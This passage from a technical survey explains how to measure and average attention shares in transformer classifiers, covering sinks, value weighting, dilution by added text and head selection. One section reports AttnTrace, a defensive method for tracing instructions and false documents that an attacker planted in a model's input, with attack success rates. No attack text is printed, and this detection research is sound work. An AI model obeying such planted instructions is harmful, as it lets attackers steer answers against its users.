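These are the weights the head would have if a mask removed the structural tokens and all the remaining scores stayed the same. They do not predict what happens when someone removes one sink from a working model. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) reports such an experiment in models that read both images and text. Removing a sink among the image tokens shifted the attention to the sink in the text instead of the object in question, and the answers hardly changed.

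Content shares are also unreliable when little attention goes to content. A head with 98% of its weight on structural tokens, 1.5% on relevant text and 0.5% on distractors has a content share of 75% for the relevant text. Only the structural share shows that the head barely attends to content. If a structural token stores evidence, the content share excludes that evidence.

Value weighting keeps every token in the calculation and multiplies its weight by the length of the vector it supplies. This is the measure of Kobayashi and colleagues, turned into a region share. Let W_O(l,h) be the part of the output matrix that belongs to head h. Then

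f(l,h,j) = v(l,h,j) W_O(l,h)

vw(l,h,R) = Σ a(l,h,j) ‖f(l,h,j)‖ over j in R / Σ a(l,h,j) ‖f(l,h,j)‖ over all j

The double bars mean the length, or norm, of a vector. If the model adds a bias to its value vectors, v must include it. Heads that share value vectors still have their own parts of the output matrix, so the lengths must be calculated separately for each head. In a gated model, the decision token's gate has to multiply v before the output matrix does. Because the gate shrinks each feature by a different factor, as *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) emphasises, it does not cancel out of the share.

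Consider a row with weights of 0.12 on relevant text, 0.28 on distractors and 0.60 on structural tokens. Suppose that the vectors in these regions have lengths of 2, 1 and 0.1:

| Region | Attention share | Vector length | Weight × length | Content share | Value-weighted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 12% | 2 | 0.24 | 30% | 41% |
| Distractor | 28% | 1 | 0.28 | 70% | 48% |
| Structural | 60% | 0.1 | 0.06 | removed | 10% |

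The products add up to 0.58. Dividing each by that total gives the last column, which sums to less than 100% only because of rounding. The content share raises the relevant text from 12% to 30% but leaves its ratio to the distractors at 0.43. Value weighting doubles that ratio to 0.86, because the relevant vectors are twice as long as the distractors'. It also includes the structural tokens, weighted by the measured length of their vectors. If those vectors had a length of 1, as they might if the tokens stored content, their value-weighted share would be 54%.

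Vector length also varies systematically among ordinary words. Kobayashi and colleagues found that rarer words in BERT tend to have longer vectors (rank correlation 0.75), but that rarity has almost no correlation with attention weight (0.06). A distractor full of common words may therefore have a much smaller value-weighted share than its share of attention.

Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, computed both kinds of share on the same inputs. They placed the names of fruits on a hidden grid and gave language models a random walk across it, as a list of fruit names. The prompt then showed six examples of moving two steps in one direction and asked for the result of another such move. At the last input position, the researchers measured how attention was split between the walk and the examples:

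walk share = Σ a(j) over the walk / Σ a(j) over the walk and the examples

For the second measure, they replaced each a(j) with the length of a(j) f(j). They calculated both ratios for each head and input and averaged them over all heads and 300 inputs per type of grid. Adding 16 solved problems with other fruit arrangements to the prompt increased the walk's share on both measures, especially in the middle and later layers.

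The agreement makes it less likely that the increase in attention fell only on tokens with short vectors. But it provides little evidence about sinks, because the denominators exclude all structural tokens. They also exclude the 16 added problems, so the walk's share of the whole row could have fallen while its share relative to the examples rose.

### What vector lengths leave out

A length has no direction. Two distractor tokens can supply long vectors that point in opposite directions and cancel out, and value weighting still counts both in full. Cunningham and Cirone's contribution weights address this by measuring how far each token's vector points along the head's total output, o = Σⱼ a(j) f(j):

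c(j) = o · a(j) f(j) / ‖o‖² = a(j) × (‖f(j)‖ / ‖o‖) × cos(o, f(j))

The contribution weights in a row sum to one, and a region's contribution is the sum of its tokens' weights. A negative weight means that the token's contribution opposes the head's output.

In the worked row, let the distractor region consist of two tokens with opposite vectors, and let the structural vector point away from the relevant one:

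| Token | Weight | Vector f | Weight × vector | Contribution weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 0.12 | (2, 0) | (0.24, 0) | 1.33 |
| First distractor | 0.14 | (0, 1) | (0, 0.14) | 0 |
| Second distractor | 0.14 | (0, −1) | (0, −0.14) | 0 |
| Structural | 0.60 | (−0.1, 0) | (−0.06, 0) | −0.33 |

The output is (0.18, 0). The attention weights and lengths are unchanged, so the distractors still have a value-weighted share of 48%, but together they add nothing to the output. The relevant token contributes 133% of the output, and the structural token cancels the extra 33 points.

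These figures are not shares of a whole, and they become very large when the output is close to zero, which is common in heads that mostly attend to a sink. Cunningham and Cirone also define a version that replaces o with the combined output of all heads in the layer. This version is less sensitive to such heads and sums to one over all heads and positions together.

To compare the measures in four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, they ranked tokens by each measure, set the vectors of the highest- or lowest-ranked tokens to zero, and recorded the change in perplexity. Contribution weights best identified which tokens mattered, followed by value weighting and then raw attention. The ranking averaged each token's score over all later positions, so the test did not single out a decision token. They also protected sinks from removal. In a separate run without that protection, removing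 the tokens with the most attention made the models collapse immediately.

For tokens after the first, direction mattered more than length. In Llama-3.1-8B, attention weights alone explained 45% of the variance in contribution weights. Multiplying them by vector length raised this to 58%, and using the cosine instead of length raised it to 83%. For the first token, attention weights explained only 8%.

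The gap between attention and contribution is therefore largest at the sink. On average, the first token in that model received 70.8% of the attention, but its contribution was 14.2%, close to its value-weighted figure of 15.9%. These averages may be unreliable, because the paper reports identical figures for the 3-billion-parameter model. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the contribution (24.3%) was higher than the value-weighted figure (14.7%), so accounting for direction does not always make a sink look smaller.

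Even a large contribution to a head's output may have nothing to do with the classifier's answer. Suppose the final layer computes the margin between two classes as the dot product of the decision token's state with a vector u. In *GLiDE*, for example, u would be the difference between the two options' rows in the matrix W. The direct effect of token j on the margin is then

d(j) = a(j) f(j) · u

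If u is (1, 0) in the example, the relevant token adds 0.24 to the margin and the structural token subtracts 0.06. If u is (0, 1), the relevant token adds nothing, even though its contribution weight is 1.33, and the two distractors each change the margin by 0.14, in opposite directions.

This formula is most accurate in the last layer, and even there it ignores the feed-forward part and any final normalisation. Later layers can amplify, reverse or erase the output of earlier ones, so a full account has to follow that output through all the layers. Classifiers such as Laya have further layers between the encoder and the scores, so they have no fixed u. The gradient of the margin with respect to the head's output can replace u, but it is valid only for small changes around the given input.

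## Correcting for region size and for added distractor text

Value weighting accounts for what each token supplies, but not for the number of tokens in a region. A region's share is a sum over its tokens, so a long region can have a large share just because of its length. If a head gave every token the same weight, a 25-token message would get 1.4% of the attention in an 1,800-token document and 50% in a 50-token document. A measured share of 5% would therefore be more than three times the even share in the longer document, but only a tenth of it in the shorter one.

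### Per-token attention, lift and the log ratio

Three measures correct for length in different ways. Let |R| be the number of tokens in the relevant region R, |D| the number in the distractor region D, and N the number of positions the head can attend to. For one decision row,

per-token attention(R) = share(R) / |R|

lift(R) = share(R) / (|R| / N)

log ratio = ln( [share(R) / |R|] / [share(D) / |D|] )

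A lift of 1 means the region gets the same share of attention as it would if attention were spread evenly across tokens. A log ratio of 0 means the average relevant token and the average distractor token get the same attention.

Lift and the log ratio can give opposite results. In the billing example, the relevant region has two of the six tokens and a share of 0.305, so its lift is 0.91, slightly below the value of 1 that an even spread would give. Yet its tokens get, on average, about five times as much attention as the distractor tokens, a log ratio of 1.62. The lift is low because the separator gets 60% of the row's attention.

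| Measure | Question it answers | Effect of adding distractor text if all scores stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Share | How much of the head's attention goes to the region in total? | falls |
| Per-token attention | How much does an average token in the region get? | falls |
| Lift | Does the region get more than an even spread over the whole input would give it? | rises if the added tokens get less attention than the average token |
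| Log ratio | Does the head prefer relevant tokens to distractor tokens, and how strongly? | none |

*Spectral Probe-Circuits* uses selectivity, a close relative of lift, to find heads that attend to particular positions. For a single target among T tokens, it divides the attention on the target by 1/(T − 1). A head's selectivity must exceed 30 for the head to count as specialised in a pattern, and 50 for it to enter the set of heads that the study disables together. Whether a region can reach a threshold like these depends on its size and the input length, because lift can't exceed N/|R|. The maximum is 256 for a single token in a 256-token input, but only 3 for a 20-token region in a 60-token input. The study also measures selectivity for randomly chosen targets, 500 per model, to see how high it gets by chance. The same check works for regions, using random spans of the same length as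 the relevant text.

Correcting for length changes how some earlier figures compare. Khan and colleagues found that Laya's option names affected the choice more than the question did, despite getting less attention (12.3% against 27.4%). Inputs averaged 101 tokens, so a two-token name would have a lift of about 6. The question would have to be only four or five tokens long to match that, so the names probably got more attention per token.

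Per-token measures still depend on which tokens the analyst includes in the region. Suppose 3 of 20 relevant tokens have an exponentiated score of 40 each, and the other 17 have about 1.6 each, for an average of 7.4. If the distractor tokens score 1 each, the head's attention per token is 7.4 times as high on relevant text as on distractors when the region includes all 20 tokens. It is 40 times as high when the region includes only the 3 decisive ones.

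### The dilution formula

The effect of added text follows from the softmax. Let the relevant region have m tokens with score a, and the distractor region n tokens with score b. Let c be the sum of the exponentiated scores of all structural tokens. The relevant tokens then contribute m eᵃ to the softmax denominator, and the distractors contribute n eᵇ, so

relevant share = m eᵃ / (m eᵃ + n eᵇ + c)

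Only the denominator grows with n. The share therefore falls with every added distractor token, even if no score changes.

If m = 20, a − b = 2, eᵇ = 1 and c = 400, with 40 structural tokens, each relevant token contributes e² ≈ 7.4, each distractor token 1 and each structural token 10 on average. With 100 distractor tokens, the relevant share is 147.8 / (147.8 + 100 + 400) ≈ 0.23. The relevant region has 20 of the 160 tokens, or 12.5%, so its lift is 0.23 / 0.125 ≈ 1.8.

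| Distractor tokens | Relevant share | Distractor share | Structural share | Lift of the relevant region | Relevant to distractor attention, per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 15% | 62% | 1.8 | 7.4 to 1 |
| 300 | 17% | 35% | 47% | 3.1 | 7.4 to 1 |
| 800 | 11% | 59% | 30% | 4.7 | 7.4 to 1 |

The head's preference is constant, but an analyst who looked at only one measure would mistake the fall in share for distraction or the rise in lift for greater focus. Lift rises because it compares the relevant tokens with the average token, and that average falls from 4.0 to 1.6 as low-scoring text is added. With ever more distractor text, lift would approach 7.4. A change in share or lift alone therefore can't show that a head's preference has changed.

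Removing the structural tokens does not solve the problem. In this example, adding distractor text still lowers the relevant region's content share from 60% to 16% and raises its lift among the content tokens from 3.6 to 6.4.

The log ratio shows only that the scores did not cause the fall in share. The fall could still well change the answer, because with 800 distractor tokens the relevant text has less than half its former weight in the head's output.

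Real tokens in a region have different scores, but the formula stays exact if eᵃ and eᵇ stand for the average exponentiated score in each region. *From Noise to Diversity* (2026) proves a version of this for two groups of tokens. It also allows the analyst to split a change in attention into two parts:

change in ln(relevant share / distractor share) = change in ln(m / n) + change in (a − b)

The first part comes from length and the second, the log ratio, from preference. In the example, going from 100 to 800 distractor tokens changes the left side by −ln 8 ≈ −2.08, so length accounts for the whole change.

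*From Noise to Diversity* observed both parts in one experiment. The experiment appended random vectors to the prompts of a mathematics model and tracked attention as the model wrote its solutions. The attention per random vector fell, while the attention per question token stayed comparatively uniform. Dilution within a head would have lowered both by the same factor, so the scores probably changed as well. The measured score gap between ordinary tokens and random vectors did broadly grow during generation.

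In the study by Huynh and colleagues, adding distractor images lowered the target image's share of attention but not the preference for it. The target's share of the attention that question tokens gave to images fell from 0.57–0.66 with one distractor to 0.23–0.39 with five. If all images have about the same number of tokens, the target got 1.3 to 1.9 times as much attention as the single distractor, and 1.5 to 3.2 times as much as the average of the five.

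The log ratio is undefined if a mask gives one region a weight of exactly zero. Like the content share, it should be reported with the raw shares.

### Distractors that score almost as high as the evidence

How much an added token dilutes the evidence depends on its score. *THE FIRST DROP OF INK* (Gao, Chen and Huang, 2026) studied this in four language models that answer questions from a collection of passages. One passage, the gold passage, contained the answer. Distractors of 100 to 150 tokens each filled the rest of the context, which ranged from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. Hard distractors were Wikipedia passages that a keyword search returned for the question, excluding any that a language model found to contain the answer. The other distractors were either easy, a few repeated sentences about green grass and blue sky, or random Wikipedia passages.

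They kept the context length fixed and varied the proportion of hard distractors. The table gives accuracy on one of the four datasets, Natural Questions, at 128,000 tokens with easy filler:

| Model | No hard distractors | 1% hard | 10% hard | 100% hard | Part of the total loss that occurs by 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 55.5% | 35.0% | 29.0% | 23.0% | 82% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.0% | 85.5% | 72.5% | 62.0% | 58% |
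| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.0% | 69.0% | 45.5% | 32.5% | 63% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 91.5% | 88.0% | 84.5% | 77.5% | 50% |

If every hard distractor did equal harm, the first 10% of them would cause 10% of the loss. Each accuracy is based on 200 questions and could be off by up to about 7 points, but the steep initial drop appears across models and datasets. It occurs mainly in long contexts. At 4,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B scored 89.0% without hard distractors and 89.5% with 10% hard distractors.

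To explain this, Gao and colleagues measured attention scores in Llama-3.1-8B. They used 50 questions to find the 1 to 2% of heads that gave the gold passage the highest scores, then measured those heads on the other 150. At the last position of the prompt, the gold passage scored 7 to 10 above the easy distractors but only 2 to 3 above the hard ones. The average gap between easy and hard distractors was 5.83, so a hard token contributed about e^5.83 ≈ 340 times as much to the softmax denominator as an easy one. When a tenth of the distractor text was hard, it accounted for about 97% of the distractors' contribution to the denominator.

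The dilution formula converts these margins into approximate attention shares. Suppose the gold passage has 100 tokens and scores 8.33 above the easy filler and 2.5 above the hard distractors, and ignore structural tokens. Then 128,000 tokens of easy filler receive only as much attention as 31 gold tokens, and the gold passage gets 76% of the total. Its share drops to 42% if 1% of the filler is hard, 8% if 10% is hard, and 1% if all of it is hard. The formula that Gao and colleagues published treats the gold passage as a single token. With only easy filler, it would give a share of 3% instead of 76%, but the share would still fall fastest as the first hard distractors are added.

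These shares are rough, because the margins compare average scores and a few high-scoring tokens can dominate a passage's attention. They also apply only to heads chosen for attending to the gold passage. The score gap between easy and hard distractors shrank from 8.0 when 1% of the distractors were hard to 4.1 when 90% were. Adding text can therefore change both the length term and the preference term, so an analyst has to measure the log ratio again for each amount of text.

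Two further experiments cast doubt on whether dilution alone explains the errors. In one, the researchers divided all attention scores by 0.9, which should shift attention toward the highest-scoring tokens. Accuracy fell at every proportion of hard distractors. They point out that the change affects every head in a model that was trained without it, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of dilution.

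In the other experiment, they shortened the context from 131,000 tokens, removing only hard passages in one series and only random passages in the other. Accuracy improved by nearly the same amount in both as the context shrank to 47,000 tokens. The series diverged only at 27,000 tokens, where hard passages made up 3% of the distractors in the first series and 97% in the second. Simple dilution can explain the similar gains only if random passages also compete strongly for attention. Otherwise, length must harm these models in some other way.

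### Dilution and accuracy in a classifier

Khan and T tested added text on Laya, with 177 messages from five tasks. They compared the released model with two versions they had trained further, one on short texts and one that also saw messages embedded in long documents. For this test, they set the input window to 2,048 tokens so that the software cut nothing. They then added text before, around or after the message. The released model's accuracy, averaged over the message's position, was:

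| Kind of added text | None | 100 tokens | 300 tokens | 800 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office boilerplate | 79% | 61% | 52% | 52% |
| Encyclopedic sentences | 79% | 65% | 61% | 57% |
| Messages from other tasks | 79% | 48% | 46% | 42% |

The first 100 tokens of boilerplate lowered accuracy by 18 points, and 800 tokens lowered it by 27. Messages from other tasks, which look like the evidence but don't bear on the question, lowered it by 37. Such messages might have a higher score b in the formula. But they could also cause more errors once the model has attended to them, for example if it takes a complaint from another task as evidence. Accuracy alone can't distinguish these explanations, and Khan and T did not measure attention.

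The early loss is consistent with dilution. If the decision token attended only to a 25-token message and filler, with the same attention score for every token, the message's share of attention would fall from 100% to 20% after 100 filler tokens were added and to 3% after 800, so most of the loss would occur within the first 100.

The effect of position is harder to explain this way, because the formula has no term for where the text is. With 800 tokens of boilerplate, the released model scored 62% when the message came first, 42% when it was in the middle and 51% when it came last. The problem is clearer in the model trained on long documents. When the message started 100 tokens into the document, lengthening the document from 400 to 1,200 tokens barely changed accuracy, which went from 67% to 69%. When the message came at the end, the same extra text lowered accuracy from 83% to 72%. If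 the scores had been constant, the extra text would have diluted attention to the message equally in both positions.

Laya's sliding window probably explains part of this. The question and options take up 26 to 67 tokens in these tasks, so in the 18 local layers most markers can attend to a message at the start of the text, but none can attend to one that starts 100 tokens later. Filler outside the window also can't dilute the markers' attention in those layers.

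The window can't be the whole explanation, because all three versions have the same window. When Khan and T moved the message from the start of a long document to 100 tokens in, the version trained on long documents fell only from 84% to 74%, while the version trained on short texts fell from 82% to 34%. Training on long documents can evidently reduce the effect of neutral filler. It did not help with messages from other tasks, where both versions scored 44% at 800 tokens.

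Khan and T suspect that the model judges the document as a whole, so a document that is mostly boilerplate seems unremarkable. They did not test this directly, but when they ran documents with no message, the released model gave the same answer to the sentiment question for 90.7% of them. Filler may therefore push the model towards a default answer as well as diluting the evidence. The filler came from small pools of sentences, so real long documents may affect the model differently.

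### Length-matched filler as a control

To separate the effect of a distractor's content from that of its length, the analyst needs a second version of each input, with neutral filler in place of the distractor. The filler should match the distractor's position, delimiters and token count under the classifier's own tokenizer. Both versions then have the same total number of tokens, the same distance from the decision token to the evidence and the same reach for every sliding window. A third version with no added text is a baseline for measuring the combined effect of adding text. For pictures, Huynh and colleagues use black images as a length control.

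Suppose a 20-token relevant region gets 10% of the attention when it appears with a 100-token distractor, which gets 30%. When 100 tokens of neutral filler replace the distractor, the relevant region gets 20% and the filler 10%. The log ratio of attention per relevant token to attention per added token is ln(0.005 / 0.003) = 0.51 with the distractor and ln(0.010 / 0.001) = 2.30 with the filler. Relative to a relevant token, a distractor token therefore gets six times as much attention as a filler token. Since the distractor and filler are the same length, this difference must come from their content.

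The choice of filler can have a large effect. On HotpotQA, another dataset Gao and colleagues used, Llama-3.1-8B scored 70% with 128,000 tokens of repeated filler sentences and 49% with random Wikipedia passages, with no hard distractors in either case. Repeated sentences get such low attention scores that they hardly compete for attention, so almost any real distractor would look harmful by comparison. Varied, ordinary text is a better control, and results from two or three kinds of filler are more convincing than results from one.

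The analyst should also run the filler alone through the classifier. If the classifier mostly gives one answer, as happened with boilerplate in Laya, added text will seem to have no effect on inputs for which that answer is correct. The test set then needs a balanced mix of correct answers, and the analyst should report results for each answer separately.

Length matching also matters when comparing correct with incorrect answers. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) reports that the reasoning model Qwen3-4B-Thinking gave much more attention to distractor tokens when its answer was wrong. If longer distractors cause more errors, this difference can appear even when the model's per-token preference stays the same. An analyst can rule out this explanation by comparing only inputs with equal amounts of distractor text or by using the log ratio.

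A test that varies the number of distractors should likewise keep their type constant. In *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models*, Bae, Ok and colleagues (2025) added one to four objects to each picture, all from the same category. When they kept the number at four and varied the category instead, objects associated with a wrong answer lowered accuracy the most in their recognition task, while objects associated with the right answer lowered it little or not at all.

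## Combining shares across heads, layers and inputs

The measures so far describe a single decision row. In Laya, 200 inputs with three options each give 268,800 rows. To report one number for a classifier, the analyst has to combine these rows, and different rules for combining them can give very different results.

### The plain mean

The simplest rule averages a region's share over all heads and layers. With L layers of H heads each,

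mean share(R) = (1 / (L × H)) Σ share(l,h,R), summed over all l and h

Taking the mean over all heads and layers requires no choice of heads, and the mean shares of all regions still sum to one. But it assumes that every head matters equally for the answer and that a weight of 0.1 means the same in every layer. Both assumptions are probably false, because heads add vectors of different lengths and a token's state in a late layer contains content from other tokens.

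Lin and colleagues use this mean for their driving models and call it a descriptive indicator. They also trained a version that states its decision before its reasoning. In this version, the image's mean share was 1.7 times as high in the direction task and 1.5 times as high in the path task. To measure dependence on the image, they replaced it with a black frame and recorded the drop in the log-probability of the correct decision. That drop was 5.1 times as large in the direction task and 1.3 times as large in the path task. The mean share therefore rose with dependence in both tasks, but it poorly indicated how much dependence rose.

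Taking the mean across heads gives every head the same weight and discards the differences between them. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) gives an example in which a language model read a football report and answered a question about a kicker's shortest field goal. One head in layer 19 attended to the three distances in the answer, while a head in layer 6 and another in layer 25 attended to seemingly unrelated text.

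### Layer profiles and bands

A layer profile averages over heads only, giving one value per layer, so it shows differences between layers but not between heads. In Laya, the plain mean of the markers' attention to their option's name would be 5.4%, less than half the 12.3% in the six layers where it is highest.

Averaging over a band of neighbouring layers reduces noise, but the result can depend on where the band begins and ends. *Training-Free Spectral Fingerprints of Voice Processing in Transformers* (2025) checked this for a measure computed over layers 2 to 5. Moving the band one layer earlier or later did not change the direction of the effect or the layer where it peaked. An analyst can run the same check or use boundaries from the architecture, such as Laya's division into local and global layers.

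Some explanation methods use only the last layer, so they leave out the evidence that the decision token received in earlier layers. Averaging shares across heads, layers or inputs leaves out evidence that reaches the decision token through other tokens. Attention rollout is meant to capture this indirect evidence by multiplying the attention matrices of successive layers.

### Maximum and weighted averages

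The maximum over heads can reveal a specialised head that an average hides, but it is biased upwards. Suppose all 448 heads have a true share of 0.10, and the measurement errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.02. The highest measured share will then be about 0.16 on average. The maxima for two regions can also come from different heads, so they may add up to more than one.

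A weighted average keeps all heads but gives some more weight than others. *Training-Free Spectral Fingerprints* compared uniform weights with weights proportional to each head's total attention and found the same direction of effect and peak layer with both. With an ordinary softmax, every row sums to one, so all heads have the same total attention and the two schemes are identical. Their agreement is therefore not evidence of robustness. The study's third scheme, which learned the weights from data, is a better test of robustness. It gave smoother curves but the same conclusions for the early layers.

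Analysts can also give more weight to heads with focused attention. *Calibrating Transformer Attention via Task-Space Sensitivity Feedback* (2025) weighted heads by entropy, a measure of how widely their attention spreads. On the sentiment dataset SST-2, its classifier reached 87.0% accuracy with these weights and 82.6% with a plain average. This improvement in accuracy does not show which text the classifier's answers depend on. When used to measure region shares, entropy weights would also favour sink heads unless the analyst removed structural tokens first, because a head with 90% of its attention on one separator is very focused.

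Weighting attention by gradients takes into account its effect on the output. *GLIMPSE* (2025), a method for models that read images and text, multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of the output with respect to that weight and sets negative products to zero. It also gives more weight to heads whose attention falls where the gradients are positive, whereas an earlier method by Chefer and colleagues averaged the heads uniformly. Setting negative products to zero can hide the influence of distractors. If the output is the margin of the correct answer, a distractor that favours a wrong answer tends to have negative products, which are then left out of the result. A study of distractors therefore needs to total positive and negative products separately.

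The analyst can sum d(j), the direct effect on the margin between two classes, over all heads in a layer without weighting the heads, because their outputs add up.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues learn the weights from experiments. Their method, AT2, gives each head a coefficient θ(l,h) and scores a piece of text as

score(R) = Σ θ(l,h) × share(l,h,R), summed over all l and h

To find the coefficients, they removed random parts of the input, recorded how the probability of the model's response changed, and fitted θ to predict those changes. Once θ is fitted, scoring a new input requires no removals. The scores were about as accurate as those of methods that run many removals for every input, even where plain averaging was quite inaccurate. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) takes a similar approach to images. It predicts the effect of blocking attention to a region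 from the region's mean attention in each head, which gives 1,152 features for a model with 32 layers of 36 heads. Learned scores are predicted effects rather than shares, so they need not sum to one.

### Average first or divide first

Measures that involve a ratio, such as the content share, depend on the order of operations. Take two heads:

| Head | Relevant | Distractor | Structural | Content share of the relevant text |
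|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 50% |
| B | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.90 | 10% |
| Mean share | 0.205 | 0.245 | 0.55 | 46% |

Averaging the shares first and then removing the structural tokens gives 0.205 / 0.450 = 46%. Calculating each head's content share first and then averaging gives (50% + 10%) / 2 = 30%.

The first order counts head A eight times as heavily as head B, because A gives 0.80 of its attention to content and B only 0.10. It gives the fraction of the two heads' combined attention to content that goes to the relevant text. The second order counts both heads equally, even though B hardly attends to content. Matsutani and colleagues used the second order when they averaged the walk's share over heads and inputs.

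The log ratio has the same problem. For two regions of equal length, it is −0.18 when calculated from the mean shares and −1.10 when calculated for each of the two heads and then averaged. Value-weighted shares also have this problem, because summing the products of attention weight and vector length over all heads before dividing gives more influence to heads with longer vectors.

Averaging before dividing is the safer default for content shares, because the ratios are unstable for heads that attend almost entirely to sinks. The order also matters when combining inputs, because dividing first gives an input with 2% of its attention on content the same weight as one with 80%. A report should state the order used for both heads and inputs.

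### Selecting heads

If most heads have little to do with the evidence, it makes sense to study the few that do. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Focus Directions Make Your Language Models Pay More Attention to Relevant Contexts*, looked for such heads in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The model answered questions from 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer. For each of the model's 672 heads, they summed the attention to that document and averaged the sum over the response tokens and the dataset. They called the highest-scoring heads contextual heads.

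Only 2 heads scored above 0.2, and 37 scored above 0.1. 83% of the heads gave the relevant document no more than 0.05, the share each document would get if a head divided all its attention equally among them. A plain mean would therefore mostly describe heads that attend little to the evidence.

To study errors, Zhu and colleagues used only questions that the model could answer from the relevant document alone. When the model also answered correctly from all 20 documents, the top head gave the relevant document 0.290 of its attention and the highest-scoring irrelevant document 0.125. When the model answered incorrectly, those shares were 0.106 and 0.202. This comparison is strict because it uses the highest of 19 irrelevant documents. Compared with the average irrelevant document, the relevant one got about 13 times as much attention in correct cases and still 3 times as much in wrong ones.

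Zhu and colleagues then increased the heads' attention to the relevant document on held-out test questions. The strongest setting, applied to the top 20 heads, raised accuracy from 59% to 91.6%. A weaker setting raised accuracy by less than 0.3% when applied to fewer than 20 random heads. These two results use different settings, but all three that increased attention improved accuracy when applied to the contextual heads, so the selection did find heads that affect accuracy.

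Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, selected heads by their effect on the output. A task vector makes a language model perform a task without examples when added to the model's internal state. Yang and colleagues trained such vectors and added them at the last position of the prompt. They scored each head in the later layers by the size of its output times the size of the gradient of the correct label's probability with respect to that output. Disabling the top-scoring 10% of heads lowered accuracy far more than disabling a random 10%.

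On a sentiment prompt, the random heads attended mainly to the first token, the usual attention sink. The selected heads attended less to it and more to the final positions. A mean over all heads would therefore mostly measure attention to the sink. However, the experiment's design explains part of the difference between the selected and random heads, because a head can copy a vector from the last position only if it attends to that position.

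Disabling one head at a time may miss heads that matter together. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that disabling a single head had no significant effect on the output for most samples. It therefore disabled many heads at once, 75% in its main setting, to estimate each head's contribution.

Heads that the analyst selects for high attention need not affect the answer. In Laya, a head's share of attention on the option names was almost unrelated to the effect of disabling that head. Attention Tracker, which detects malicious instructions in prompts, also relies on selected heads, so the same caution applies to it.

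Attention can be misleading about how a model uses evidence, even in well-chosen heads. In *Counting on Thinking*, Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026) showed language models a series of letters, one per message, and asked which of two target letters had appeared more often. They estimated, across many sequences, how strongly a letter at each position affected the answer. When the models answered directly, the last letters had the most influence, and the selected heads attended most to the last letter. When the models reasoned first, all positions had nearly equal influence, but attention at the final answer still concentrated on the first and last letters. The reasoning texts that Xue and colleagues inspected contained intermediate counts, and the final position attended partly to those.

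### Averaging over the tokens of a region

A region's share and its per-token attention both treat all its tokens alike. Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) object to this in *AttnTrace*, because only a few tokens in a text may have attention weights that reflect its influence. They wanted to find texts that an attacker had planted in a language model's input to cause a particular answer. Their baseline, direct average attention, averages over all heads, layers, output tokens and tokens of a text. They point out that high weights tend to fall on a few tokens, often punctuation such as periods, so the average includes many weights that are mostly noise. They also note that if several planted texts support the same answer, the texts split the attention between them.

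AttnTrace averages only the K tokens with the highest weights in each text:

top-K(R) = (1/K) Σ ā(j), summed over the K tokens in R with the highest ā(j)

Here ā(j) is the attention on token j, averaged over heads, layers and output tokens. To keep similar texts from drawing attention away from each other, AttnTrace also draws random subsets of the texts, runs the model on each subset and averages the scores. By default, K is 5 and there are 30 subsets, each containing 40% of the texts.

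In the main experiments, every method named the five texts most likely to have caused the answer. The table gives the proportion that the attacker had in fact planted, for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

| Planted text and dataset | Direct average | AT2 | AttnTrace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, MuSiQue | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| Instructions, NarrativeQA | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| Instructions, QMSum | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
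| False documents, NQ | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| False documents, HotpotQA | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.95 |
| False documents, MS-MARCO | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.89 |

In a test with three planted instructions per input, removing the five texts that AttnTrace found cut the attack's success rate from 77% to 1%, so those texts did affect the answers. AT2 did better than the direct average on instructions but worse on false documents. Wang and colleagues suspect that a head's importance depends on the task. If so, an analyst should fit the coefficients on the classifier's own task.

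Both parts of AttnTrace seem to help. In one test with small subsets and five planted instructions, averaging the top 5 tokens instead of all of them improved precision by 10%. Averaging the top 5 to 10 tokens worked best.

For a classifier, top-K averaging has two drawbacks. It favours long regions, which have more chances to contain a few high weights, so the regions should have similar lengths. It also relies partly on punctuation. Wang and colleagues suspect that periods collect information about their sentence, which an analyst would discard by labelling every period as structural. Punctuation inside the evidence should therefore have its own label.

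Random subsets are less suitable for studying distraction because they remove some of the competing text, and the analyst usually wants to know how the classifier behaves when that text is present. The published formula also divides a text's total score by the number of all subsets, not by the number that contained the text. If one text happened to appear in 15 subsets and another in 12, the first text's score would be 25% higher even if both received equal attention. Dividing by the number of appearances avoids this.

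### Learning the combination from people

Mihaila's ExpNet is a small neural network that learns from human rationales which words are important. For each token, it takes 24 attention weights from BERT's last layer, with each of the 12 heads supplying the weight from [CLS] to the token and the weight from the token to [CLS]. A hidden layer of 16 units then helps convert these weights into the probability that a person would mark the token as important.

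Mihaila trained ExpNet on two tasks at a time and tested it on a third. For two of the three datasets, a language model wrote the training rationales, but people annotated all the test sets. The table gives the F1 score, which combines the proportion of selected tokens that people had marked with the proportion of marked tokens that the method selected:

| Method | SST-2 (sentiment) | CoLA (grammar) | HateXplain (hate speech) |
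|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 0.258 | 0.387 | 0.293 |
| Mean attention in the last layer | 0.327 | 0.353 | 0.362 |
| ExpNet | 0.398 | 0.468 | 0.473 |
| ExpNet, only weights from [CLS] to tokens | 0.397 | 0.391 | 0.484 |
| ExpNet, only weights from tokens to [CLS] | 0.269 | 0.384 | 0.503 |

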